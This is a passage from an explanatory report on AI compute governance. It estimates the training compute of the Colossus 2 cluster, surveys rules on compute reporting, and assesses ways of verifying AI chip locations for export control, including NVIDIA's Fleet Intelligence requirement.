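The filing's own counts, including a later expansion, add up to at least 440,000. Epoch AI derived the 946 MW largely from the same filing and used the cooling equipment and turbines as a check, so this agreement is limited confirmation. Cleanview counts roughly 550,000, a quarter more.

The word "processors" could also have caused a twofold error. A GB200 is strictly a module with two GPUs, so 110,000 of them might mean 220,000 GPUs. The power figure rules this out, because 220,000 GPUs would leave only 0.95 kW for each GPU and its share of the server, and the GPU alone can draw up to 1.2 kW.

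Epoch AI's figure for the whole site is 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ for each chip. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, the value that Pilz and colleagues use, the formula for training compute gives:

**C = 430,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) = 6.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP**

At this rate the site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, in about 32 hours. The low and high cases below use Epoch AI's error range for power and the usual 20% to 60% range for the share of peak speed. The low case also assumes the developer trained with 16-bit numbers, which halves the peak speed.

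| Input | Low case | Central case | High case | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 676 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | 2.0 |
| Power per chip | 2.28 kW | 2.2 kW | 2.07 kW | 1.1 |
| Peak speed per chip, FLOP per second | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 |
| Share of peak achieved | 20% | 40% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Training compute in 90 days | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 13 |

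The share of peak speed causes the most spread. It depends on the developer's software and the design of the model, so better satellite images would not narrow it. Power and number format each contribute a factor of about two, while the power per chip hardly matters. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the probable error is smaller than a factor of 13. The filing also narrows the range for power at this site, but few owners have published anything so detailed.

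Even the low case assumes that every chip spends all 90 days on one training run. If only a tenth of the chips did, the result would fall by a factor of ten, a bigger change than any input in the table can cause.

### What else a cluster may be doing

SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with two customers, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* reports that Anthropic's contract with SpaceX for computing power is worth $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI's history of the largest data centers lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Crediting both sites to their owner would make SpaceXAI's training capacity look too large and Anthropic's too small. Researchers can sometimes learn who rents space at a site, but how much each customer uses is often secret.

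Developers also use their training chips to run experiments and answer users' questions. Epoch AI's estimates for leading developers combine research, training and deployment, so readers can't infer the size of a developer's largest training run from its total.

Pilz and colleagues found that, between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. If this ratio still applied to Colossus 2, a run of about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be a better guess than 6.7 × 10²⁷. But the ratio describes the industry as a whole, and a particular developer might devote most of a cluster to one model.

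Power capacity is also only an upper limit on use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2. Epoch AI warns that these sites may not always run at full capacity and that operators can divide them among many jobs and users.

Training across several sites creates the opposite problem, because an observer who looks at only one site will underestimate the size of the run. Connections between distant sites are usually slower than those inside a building, but developers can install faster links or make the sites exchange results less often. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already trained large models on chips at more than one campus, according to Pilz and colleagues, who expect power shortages to encourage this. They estimate that if the trend up to 2025 continued,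 the leading cluster in 2030 would need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

Neither dataset can show which sites were used together for training. Pilz and colleagues considered counting all chips that could train one model as a single cluster, wherever they were. But public reports almost never describe the network between sites, so they counted each campus separately. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. Some of its data centers may therefore be unable to work as a single cluster, while others may be parts of a larger one.

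A training run can also exceed a legal threshold at a site too small for the map. Running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, about 13,000 chips of the type used in Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. They would need about 28 MW, well below the map's usual minimum of 100 MW. The ten million H100-equivalents outside the map could form about 300 such clusters. Public data is more useful for the largest runs, which need more power than a small site can supply.

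### Which models have a public estimate?

Pilz and colleagues compared their dataset with the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's model database as of March 2025. For 12 of the runs, the dataset included a cluster that the developer used or could plausibly have used. Three of these clusters were in the dataset only because of reports about the training run itself, and they guessed another three matches from the hardware type or the owner. They found no cluster for any of the three Claude models on the list. The list itself was an estimate, because many developers had not published how much training compute they used.

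Two of the 25 models came out in 2025: xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grok 3's training compute is easier to estimate because its cluster is known. Colossus had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s from September 2024 until February 2025, when its capacity doubled and xAI released the model. If all 100,000 chips worked on Grok 3 for two to four months, using 16-bit numbers and running at 20% to 60% of their peak speed, the formula gives between 1 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers could double the upper figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has no equivalent estimate because Pilz and colleagues could not match it to a cluster.

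Developers that release their models' parameters often disclose enough to estimate training compute much more closely. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the product of these numbers, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3 further to make R1, its best-known model of 2025, so the total for R1 is somewhat higher. The same calculation gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in July 2025. These models are among the best documented of the period, but they used far less compute than Grok 3.

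Leading developers of closed models used to disclose more. OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld it for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. The largest American companies now usually don't disclose compute for their flagship models. An outsider who knows where a closed 2026 model was trained can calculate an upper limit on its training compute, as with Colossus 2, but has little basis for a lower limit.

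Even the type of chip is often unknown. Epoch AI's database had no hardware information for about half of its models when Pilz and colleagues used it. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026 and found that few developers gave hardware details. For example, news reports have said that DeepSeek trained models on Huawei chips, but its model descriptions and technical reports don't mention this.

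### What developers must report to the authorities

The European Union can obtain much better figures. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission, with supporting information, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also document the model's training compute and time, and give the record to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties have applied since August 2025.

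The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, so it should know a notified model's compute far more precisely than outsiders, whose estimates for Grok 3 are uncertain by a factor of six. The public sees little of this information. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not include compute figures, and the Act protects trade secrets. A listed model did not necessarily use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission can add less compute-intensive models on other grounds. The developer must notify the Commission, but the owner of a cluster doesn't have to do so when a customer trains such a model there.

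The United States came close to collecting data on both models and clusters. In September 2024, BIS, the agency that runs US export controls, proposed a rule to carry out the reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110. Every quarter, American companies would have had to report training runs above the order's threshold and clusters that had fast links between chips and exceeded a separate threshold. The reports would also have covered runs and clusters planned for the next six months. The cluster threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s computing with 8-bit numbers. Colossus 2 has about 22 times that capacity.

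This would have covered two of the largest gaps in the public data: clusters that their owners don't disclose, and runs that outsiders can't connect to a cluster. But BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect. The public would have gained little from it directly, because BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets companies request confidential treatment for what they report.

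California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. When they release such a model, they must publish a report covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks. The law does not require anyone to report a compute figure, so the public has to rely on the developer's judgment of whether a model is over the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which also concerns the developers of the most compute-intensive models, takes effect in January 2027.

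Securities law has produced more public detail about Colossus 2 than any of these AI laws, because SpaceX had to describe its business to investors before selling them shares. The company still had some choice about what to include. Morningstar reports that an early draft of the filing gave the construction cost per megawatt of the site's first two clusters, and that SpaceX removed it from a later version.

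## How can a chip's location be verified?

Export licenses cover particular chips, which a buyer can resell or move. A satellite image can show that a data center has enough power for 100,000 chips, but not whether a particular chip is inside. Officials can check a chip's location by reading shipping papers or sending an inspector. They could also send the chip a message over the internet and time its reply, which requires no visit and can be done every day. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes a detailed case for timing replies, and many later proposals build on it.

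### How a reply limits the distance

The method relies on trusted landmark servers at known places. The chip needs a private key, a secret number with which it signs messages. The landmark has the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
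3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
4. The landmark converts this time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signature is a form of attestation that proves which chip replied, as long as the key stays secret. The fresh random number stops an owner from recording one reply and playing it back after moving the chip. NVIDIA already runs a remote attestation service, which compares a GPU's signed report with a reference record to show that nobody has altered the system. This comparison normally happens once, when the computer running a job starts up. A location check would have to repeat the exchange, because the chip could move later.

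The distance comes from a short formula:

**D ≤ v × t / 2**

D is the distance between the landmark and the chip, v is the speed of the signal, and t is the time from sending the number to receiving the reply. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond in t adds 100 km to the maximum distance. IAPS writes the formula with the one-way time, which gives the same result.

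Suppose a company ships a chip to a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 2 ms:

D ≤ 200 × 2 / 2 = 200 km

Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 ms over fiber, even if the cable were perfectly straight and the chip signed instantly, so a chip that replied in 2 ms can't be there. Radio signals travel faster than light in fiber, at almost 300 km per millisecond, but even at that speed the 2 ms reply puts the chip within 300 km of Singapore, and a reply from Guangzhou would take more than 17 ms.

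The same reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is in Johor, because a circle with a 200 km radius around Singapore also includes Singapore itself, other parts of southern Malaysia and nearby parts of Indonesia. Each landmark in another city would add a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

If the reply took 40 ms, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away. It might be in Guangzhou, or in Johor on a congested network.

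Internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. IAPS also found that round trips between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 ms, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes 200 ms or more is consistent with any location on the planet.

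A regulator can deal with this by setting a time limit for each landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply over fiber in less than 20 ms would rule out Hainan and everywhere farther away. A slower reply would not settle where the chip is, and someone would have to investigate. A cautious regulator could base the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, and accept only replies under about 13 ms. But IAPS tried this stricter limit on real network timings and suspects that it would often fail to clear nearby chips, perhaps more than half the time.

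IAPS also worked through a case with timings between real data centers. A Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The average one-way time is 4.665 ms, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka and can't be in China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the maximum distance to 4,848 km, more than three times the real distance from Osaka to Shanghai. This measurement gives officials a reason to ask where the chip is, though it doesn't show that the chip is in China.

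An owner could also delay replies on purpose. This enlarges the circle of possible locations but can't make the chip look closer to the landmark than it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that a range spanning much of the globe could itself be grounds for suspicion. Small delays near a border are harder to notice. Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad are about 100 km apart, so one extra millisecond is enough to make them hard to tell apart.

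### What cloud providers' records add

A timed reply is most useful for testing a specific claim, such as the street address in a cloud provider's asset register. Suppose Larkspur declares that a chip is at an address 50 km from a landmark, and the chip's reply takes 0.2 ms. The chip must be within 20 km of the landmark, so the declaration is false.

This test doesn't work if Larkspur gives only a cloud region as the chip's location. Region North has no single distance from the landmark, so an official can't say which reply times would contradict the claim. Larkspur could also move the chip to another building in the region and its statement would still be true, even if the export license named only one site.

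An address also makes later changes easier to interpret. If a chip at a known building has always replied in 1 ms and starts taking 6 ms, someone may have moved it. IAPS cautions that new network connections can cause the same change, so a regulator would want to ask the provider about both possibilities.

A provider's inventory of serial numbers shows which chips should reply to a location check. Without it, nobody would notice a chip that never replied. BIS does not have a complete list of its own (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). License applications and export filings show how much companies have shipped over time, but not which chips are in a building today. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, though operators in its program for pre-approved data centers must keep them and report twice a year.

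Providers may be able to answer questions about their inventories without publishing them. Flashbots, an organization that develops blockchain software, describes a public registry that lets anyone with the identifier of a certain type of host computer check whether it belongs to Google. The registry confirms only ownership, so a location check would need a similar service that confirmed the computer's physical address.

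### Where to put the landmarks

Cloud providers could also host landmarks in their data centers. The landmarks can be ordinary servers, but their positions determine how precise the results are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip could locate it very precisely. For example, a reply in 0.1 ms would put the chip within 10 km of the landmark.

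A region needs few landmarks if the nearest restricted country is far away. IAPS expects that several would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need roughly one for each major city or subregion. IAPS estimates that the world would need several dozen in total, costing less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

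Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. That is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the range Avellar and Grunewald give. They also estimate up to $1 million for developing the firmware, the built-in software that would let chips take part. The top of the annual range would buy about 420 H100s at $30,000 each.

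Renting space from cloud providers would be cheaper than building new sites, but not every data center is suitable. An unsigned design memo, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends sites that connect directly to the chip users' internet providers, because a cloud provider's private network can add delay.

Providers would also have a conflict of interest. If Larkspur hosted the only landmark near its chips, it would control the timing measurements used to check its own declarations. Someone who controls a landmark can make it report false times, and IAPS considers landmarks inside a restricted country especially vulnerable. Spreading the landmarks among several hosts would be safer. The memo's proposed method for combining readings stays accurate even if a fraction of the landmarks are unreliable.

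### How well has it worked?

Location checks in the cloud are older than export controls on AI chips. Cloud customers wanted to know whether their data had stayed in the agreed country, and most of the timing methods come from research on this problem. According to IAPS, that research generally assumed that a provider might move data abroad to save money. A smuggling network or a government would try harder than such a provider to avoid detection. The US standards agency NIST also explored the subject. *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, by Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, presents a proof of concept by staff of NIST, Intel and the software company HyTrust.

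Tests on ordinary networked computers have been encouraging. The design memo cites a 2022 study by Katharina Kohls and colleagues that used 80 landmarks in Europe and had a median error below 100 km. A second study achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. But a median error doesn't show how far off the worst estimates were, which a regulator would also need to know.

For AI chips, the best-known evidence is a demonstration on NVIDIA H100s. It used the chips' existing ability to prove their identity. Transformer reports that the landmarks were servers on Google Cloud Run, a service for running programs on Google's computers. Avellar and Grunewald describe the demonstration as a successful but "rudimentary" prototype. Neither account names the builder or gives the accuracy. The demonstration is therefore evidence that an H100 can take part in a location check that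 uses rented servers as landmarks, but it doesn't establish how precisely a regulator could locate a chip.

In a June 2026 field test, Alpay and Alpay (2026), *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented cloud GPUs and tried to check the providers' claims about their locations. They timed replies from one of the GPUs, an NVIDIA B200, using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices around the world. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, one reported an impossibly short time, probably because its own registered location was wrong, so the researchers discarded that reading. The other 168 placed the GPU within 44 km of the data center the provider had named. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 ms, which alone put the GPU within 79 km of that device. The timings also ruled out all 11 false locations that the researchers tested.

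The results for two other GPUs were less precise. The researchers could place an older V100 only to within 270 km of its declared site, because the nearest reliable device was farther away. For a GPU supposedly in Sofia, Bulgaria, they measured in the other direction, from the rented computer to fixed points on the internet. Only 30 of the 48 points gave a result. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the timings could not rule out Reykjavik. Other network records were consistent with Sofia.

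These results show how much precision depends on nearby landmarks, but they don't test whether the method resists cheating. For the B200, the measurement devices timed the host computer's reply, not a signed message from the GPU. A separate program identified the GPU from small differences in the speed of its memory. Alpay and Alpay limit their claims to cooperative hosts, since an uncooperative host could refuse to run the program.

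*The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund's campaign page for a US bill that would require location checks, claims that timed replies can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). The B200 result was more accurate than this and the other two were less accurate, so the figure is plausible only where landmarks are close and network routes are good.

Independent testing against a determined opponent has not yet produced results. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to install checks on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute will design its own attacks without showing them to Lucid in advance, and the results will be public even if the checks fail. One goal is to detect whether the GPUs have been moved without authorization. The institute's independence matters because Lucid sells verification technology.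 Lucid acknowledges that a test on 16 chips will not show how to do the same for 100,000.

### Inspections, satellite signals and shipping papers

Inspectors can confirm that a chip is in a particular rack, which isn't possible from a reply over the internet. They usually check the serial numbers of only a random sample, but a modest sample can reveal a large diversion. If 400 of Larkspur's 4,000 chips had gone missing, checking 30 at random would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing.

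The calculation assumes that the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro of preparing non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers for an inspection, after the real servers had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering. Inspectors could make the check stronger by switching on the selected chips and requiring a signed reply from each, so attestation is useful even during in-person inspections.

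Inspecting by live video costs less than visiting in person, but an operator could use AI to fake the video. An inspector can make this harder by directing staff to unexpected racks or asking them to hold up a code. BIS could instead ask the owner to send randomly selected chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country first. Data centers already replace failed chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs, so occasional requests should cause little disruption. The embassies and consulates would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a substitute chip.

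GPS is much more precise than timed replies, but its signals often can't get through data center walls, and someone with cheap equipment can imitate them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using satellite services that authenticate their signals, such as one offered by Europe's Galileo system. These could help near a border, but they would require an antenna with a clear view of the sky, and an inspector would still need to confirm that the chip was close to the antenna.

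Shipping papers can reveal a mismatch between the license, the invoice and the delivery address, and software can do much of the comparison. The papers are least useful after a resale, when companies abroad hold the later records and may not share them. Papers can also be forged.

| Method | Cost | Precision | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmarks | About 10 to 1,000 km | Chips in transit, in storage or offline |
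| On-site inspection | High for each visit | A particular rack | Moves between visits, convincing fakes |
| Live video | Lower than a visit | A room or rack, if the video is genuine | Fake video, moves between sessions |
| Random return requests | Shipping, storage and trained staff | Roughly the country | Chips outside the sample, substitutes |
| GPS | Receiver and antenna | About 3 to 100 m in good conditions | Chips behind thick walls, false signals |
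| Shipping papers | Low, with automated review | The address on the papers | Later resale, forged documents |

Avellar and Grunewald would combine these methods, using timed replies for routine monitoring and sending inspectors when something looks wrong, which suits an agency with few staff. But both methods require officials to know which chips and sites to check. In the late 1980s, international nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program, partly because their system concentrated on individual facilities. Export officials would likewise need other information, such as tips, sales records and satellite images, to find an undeclared data center.

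### False alarms, stolen keys and chips that stay silent

Honest companies would soon stop cooperating with a check that wrongly accused them. Under the formula alone, a slow reply only leaves a chip's location undecided. Some systems try to be more precise by learning how delay relates to distance in each region, but this can produce false alarms. The design memo proposes timing replies between landmarks and drawing a curve that covers about 95% of the results. If chips followed the same pattern, about one honest reading in 20 would fall outside the curve, which would mean about 200 false alarms in a single round for Larkspur's 4,000 chips.

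The memo's remedy is to use the fastest of about 20 timings and to flag a chip only if suspicious results continue for hours or days. This should remove most errors from temporary congestion. Repeating the test wouldn't help if traffic always took a long route, because every timing would be too long. In that case the regulator would need a closer landmark or information about the route. Comparing neighboring chips can also help, because Larkspur's chips share the building's internet connection. If responses from all 4,000 slowed at once, the network would be the likely cause, while a delay in only 50 would be harder to explain.

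Stolen keys are a more serious problem, because a fast, correctly signed reply doesn't prove where the chip is if another computer can produce the signature. James Petrie, a compute security specialist quoted in AI Frontiers, says NVIDIA's key is inside the chip and hard to remove. But a smuggler or hostile government would have physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that NVIDIA did not design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with such access.

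Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny differences from manufacturing, which are harder to copy than a key. Their program makes the parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. In tests on 24 H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match from two runs was correct every time.

The fingerprinting method isn't ready for use in location checks. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation in run time (29 ms) could hide a move of up to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to test whether the fingerprints survive temperature changes, transport and aging, and whether an attacker could imitate them. Better physical protection for keys is another possibility, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that versions with strong tamper resistance need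 further research.

The value of an imperfect location check depends on who is trying to evade it. IAPS expects such checks to deter companies that have a reputation to lose, and to catch some smugglers who make mistakes. Governments that don't mind being discovered could probably defeat the checks, but they would have to spend resources to do so. IAPS compares the checks to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

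Whether an older chip can be located depends on the model and on who has it. IAPS believes that security features already in NVIDIA and AMD chips could probably support timed replies after a firmware update. The V100 test suggests that even a GPU from 2017 can be roughly located if its host cooperates. But an owner of smuggled chips has no reason to install the update, so the check would do more to protect future exports than to recover chips already smuggled.

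Estimates of the time needed also differ. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. That paper is about agreements between governments, where the checks would probably have to withstand stronger opponents.

Some data centers keep their chips off the internet for security, so landmarks cannot reach them. CAIS Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act would also accept on-site audits, inventories, or certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. These options would let such sites comply, but they bring back the cost of visits and the need to trust the operator. Chips in transit are also offline, and Transformer reports that this is when smuggling typically happens. The registry of serial numbers would help because officials could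 ask for a specific chip by number if, for example, it was due to start running in Johor in March and has never responded.

Chipmakers and their customers also worry that the checks could create new security vulnerabilities. NVIDIA has said that its chips have no backdoors or remote off switches and that GPUs should have neither. Some critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a US government proposal from the 1990s that would have given officials a way to read encrypted communications. CAIS Action Fund responds that a timed reply reveals nothing about the work on the chip, can't switch the chip off and uses identity features that already exist.

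That answers the comparison with the Clipper Chip well, because the landmark needs only a signature and a time. It answers security concerns less completely. Data centers normally block messages from unknown computers, so operators would have to open a path to the landmarks, and any new software may contain mistakes. Publishing the code would let outsiders look for those mistakes. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reports that NVIDIA plans to publish the code of its own monitoring software, which also estimates location from reply times.

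The exchange can also reveal less about the chip's location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device that contacts the landmarks without identifying itself, works out its own position, and sends the regulator only a signed statement that it is in a permitted area. This would help an operator keep its sites secret, but the regulator would have to trust the hardware's measurement.

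## Who must now prove where chips are?

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips. No law imposes this requirement. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require some way of tracking or counting advanced AI chips sent abroad. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Until the act becomes law, most foreign owners must prove where their chips are only if a license or a supplier requires it.

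Some export licenses already include reporting requirements. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. According to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025), both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor their compliance. These requirements apply only to buyers with such approvals.

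### How an optional tool became a requirement

NVIDIA presented the software in December 2025 as a way for data center operators to look after their equipment. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it would probably do little against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. In May 2026 NVIDIA made the service generally available. It was free to owners of Hopper systems, the generation that includes the H100, and of the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

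The first reported pressure to join came in Southeast Asia, which US authorities regard as an important transit point for chips bound for China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that cloud companies there must enroll if they want to become NVIDIA Cloud Partners. Partners get NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which are in short supply. A company could refuse, but it might then wait longer for chips than its competitors. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the condition, and NVIDIA had not said whether existing partners would also have to enroll.

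The November 30 announcement is on firmer ground because it is NVIDIA's own, and it applies to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States.

| Date | Who has to use Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nobody |
| May 2026 | Nobody, but the service is free and generally available |
| November 2026 (reported) | Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking partner status |
| November 30, 2026 (announced) | All neoclouds outside the United States, from a date not yet given |

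NVIDIA made the change under political pressure. Both chambers of Congress were investigating whether the company had complied with export controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just returned to work after an 11-day absence. NVIDIA announced the change the day before Huang was due to answer questions from House members in private, and three days before his public hearing in the Senate.

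### What the software collects and who can see it

The agent on each server reads data without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Besides the identity and location of each GPU, the service collects power draw, temperature, software versions, how busy the chips and their memory are, and how well the links between servers perform. Some of these readings are cluster measurements that can help show whether a customer is training a large model. NVIDIA has offered only the identity and location data for BIS audits, but a neocloud that installs the agent also sends NVIDIA the rest.

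Published accounts disagree about who does the checking. NVIDIA describes a tool that customers can use during BIS audits to confirm which products they have and where they are. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes NVIDIA as the one verifying. Jacobs wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA could see if its chips were somewhere they weren't allowed, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

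Enforcement depends partly on who can open the location records. If only the customer can, BIS learns of a missing chip when it asks for an audit and the customer answers honestly. If NVIDIA can open them too, it could notice that a group of servers had stopped reporting and report the problem itself.

It's also unclear how good the location data is. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list two location fields. One is for the compute zone, which the operator assigns, so it would prove little in an audit. A location estimated from network delay would be better evidence, and NVIDIA has developed software that makes such estimates. But NVIDIA has not explained which kind of location BIS would receive or how accurate it would have to be.

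Attestation is also limited to some chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the service supports it for Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not for Hopper. The H100, a Hopper chip, can prove its identity, so NVIDIA could presumably extend attestation to it. Until then, an audit of H100s would depend on readings from a server that the operator controls. The A100 is older than any generation the service supports, although US rules restrict its export too.

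### What an audit might look like

NVIDIA has not described the procedure, but Larkspur's cluster can illustrate a possible one. Suppose Larkspur is a non-US neocloud and BIS asks it to account for the 4,000 chips in North-A. Larkspur gives BIS the chips' identifiers and locations from Fleet Intelligence, and an official compares them with the export papers. The official finds 3,900 chips listed at the right site and no data from the other 100.

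Those 100 chips may still be in the country. Some may have failed, and Larkspur may have forgotten to install the agent on some servers. At an annual failure rate of 0.45%, about 18 of Larkspur's chips would fail each year. That leaves more than 80 to explain, which is enough to justify a visit. Without the software, someone would have had to check serial numbers in two halls to find the same gap.

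The comparison works only if BIS has an independent list of what Larkspur bought. Otherwise Larkspur could leave diverted chips unenrolled and still pass the audit. NVIDIA's sales records could supply part of the missing list, though many of its chips reach their owners through server makers and resellers.

NVIDIA also says it will keep visiting customers after delivery to check that products are where they should be. Checking the live readings during a visit would help expose replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case, since a dummy server has no working GPU to produce them.

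### How many chips does it cover?

NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence covers "over 100,000 datacenter GPUs in the field". The company did not say what share of its chips this is, but Huang's sales figures up to October 2025, which add up to seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips, allow a rough estimate:

100,000 ÷ 7,000,000 = 1.4%

The true share is probably lower, because NVIDIA has sold another year's worth of chips since then. For comparison, Colossus 2 alone has about 430,000 chips, and the approvals for Humain and G42 allowed 70,000 in total.

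This percentage is a poor measure of the new requirement, however, because most of the seven million chips are outside its scope. Hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI computing power, are not neoclouds, and neither are companies and universities that buy chips for their own use. The share of non-US neoclouds' chips that already run the software would be more useful, but nobody has published it. The 100,000 chips could be a large part of those neoclouds' chips, or nearly all of them could be in American data centers that installed the software to detect overheating.

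It is also unclear which companies count as a "non-US Neocloud provider". The term may not cover a US neocloud with a data center in Malaysia, even though its chips there are as far from the US as a local competitor's. To close this gap, NVIDIA would need to define the term by where the chips are, not where the company is based. Even then, a smuggler could buy through a company that doesn't rent out computing power at all.

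### What happens to a neocloud that refuses?

TechRadar notes that NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties, and TecnoAndroid adds that NVIDIA has given no start date. The company's most obvious sanction is to stop supplying a customer. This should work well on a growing neocloud that needs each new generation of chips to keep its business, but badly on a buyer that already has the chips it wants, such as a front company set up to obtain one large shipment.

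The software can't switch off a GPU or change what it does, so chips would keep working in China even if the records showed they had been moved there. NVIDIA could then refuse to sell more, and BIS could investigate the company that bought them.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

A law could cover chips and owners that NVIDIA's own policy doesn't. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to set requirements for advanced AI chips in general, so other chipmakers would have to meet them too.

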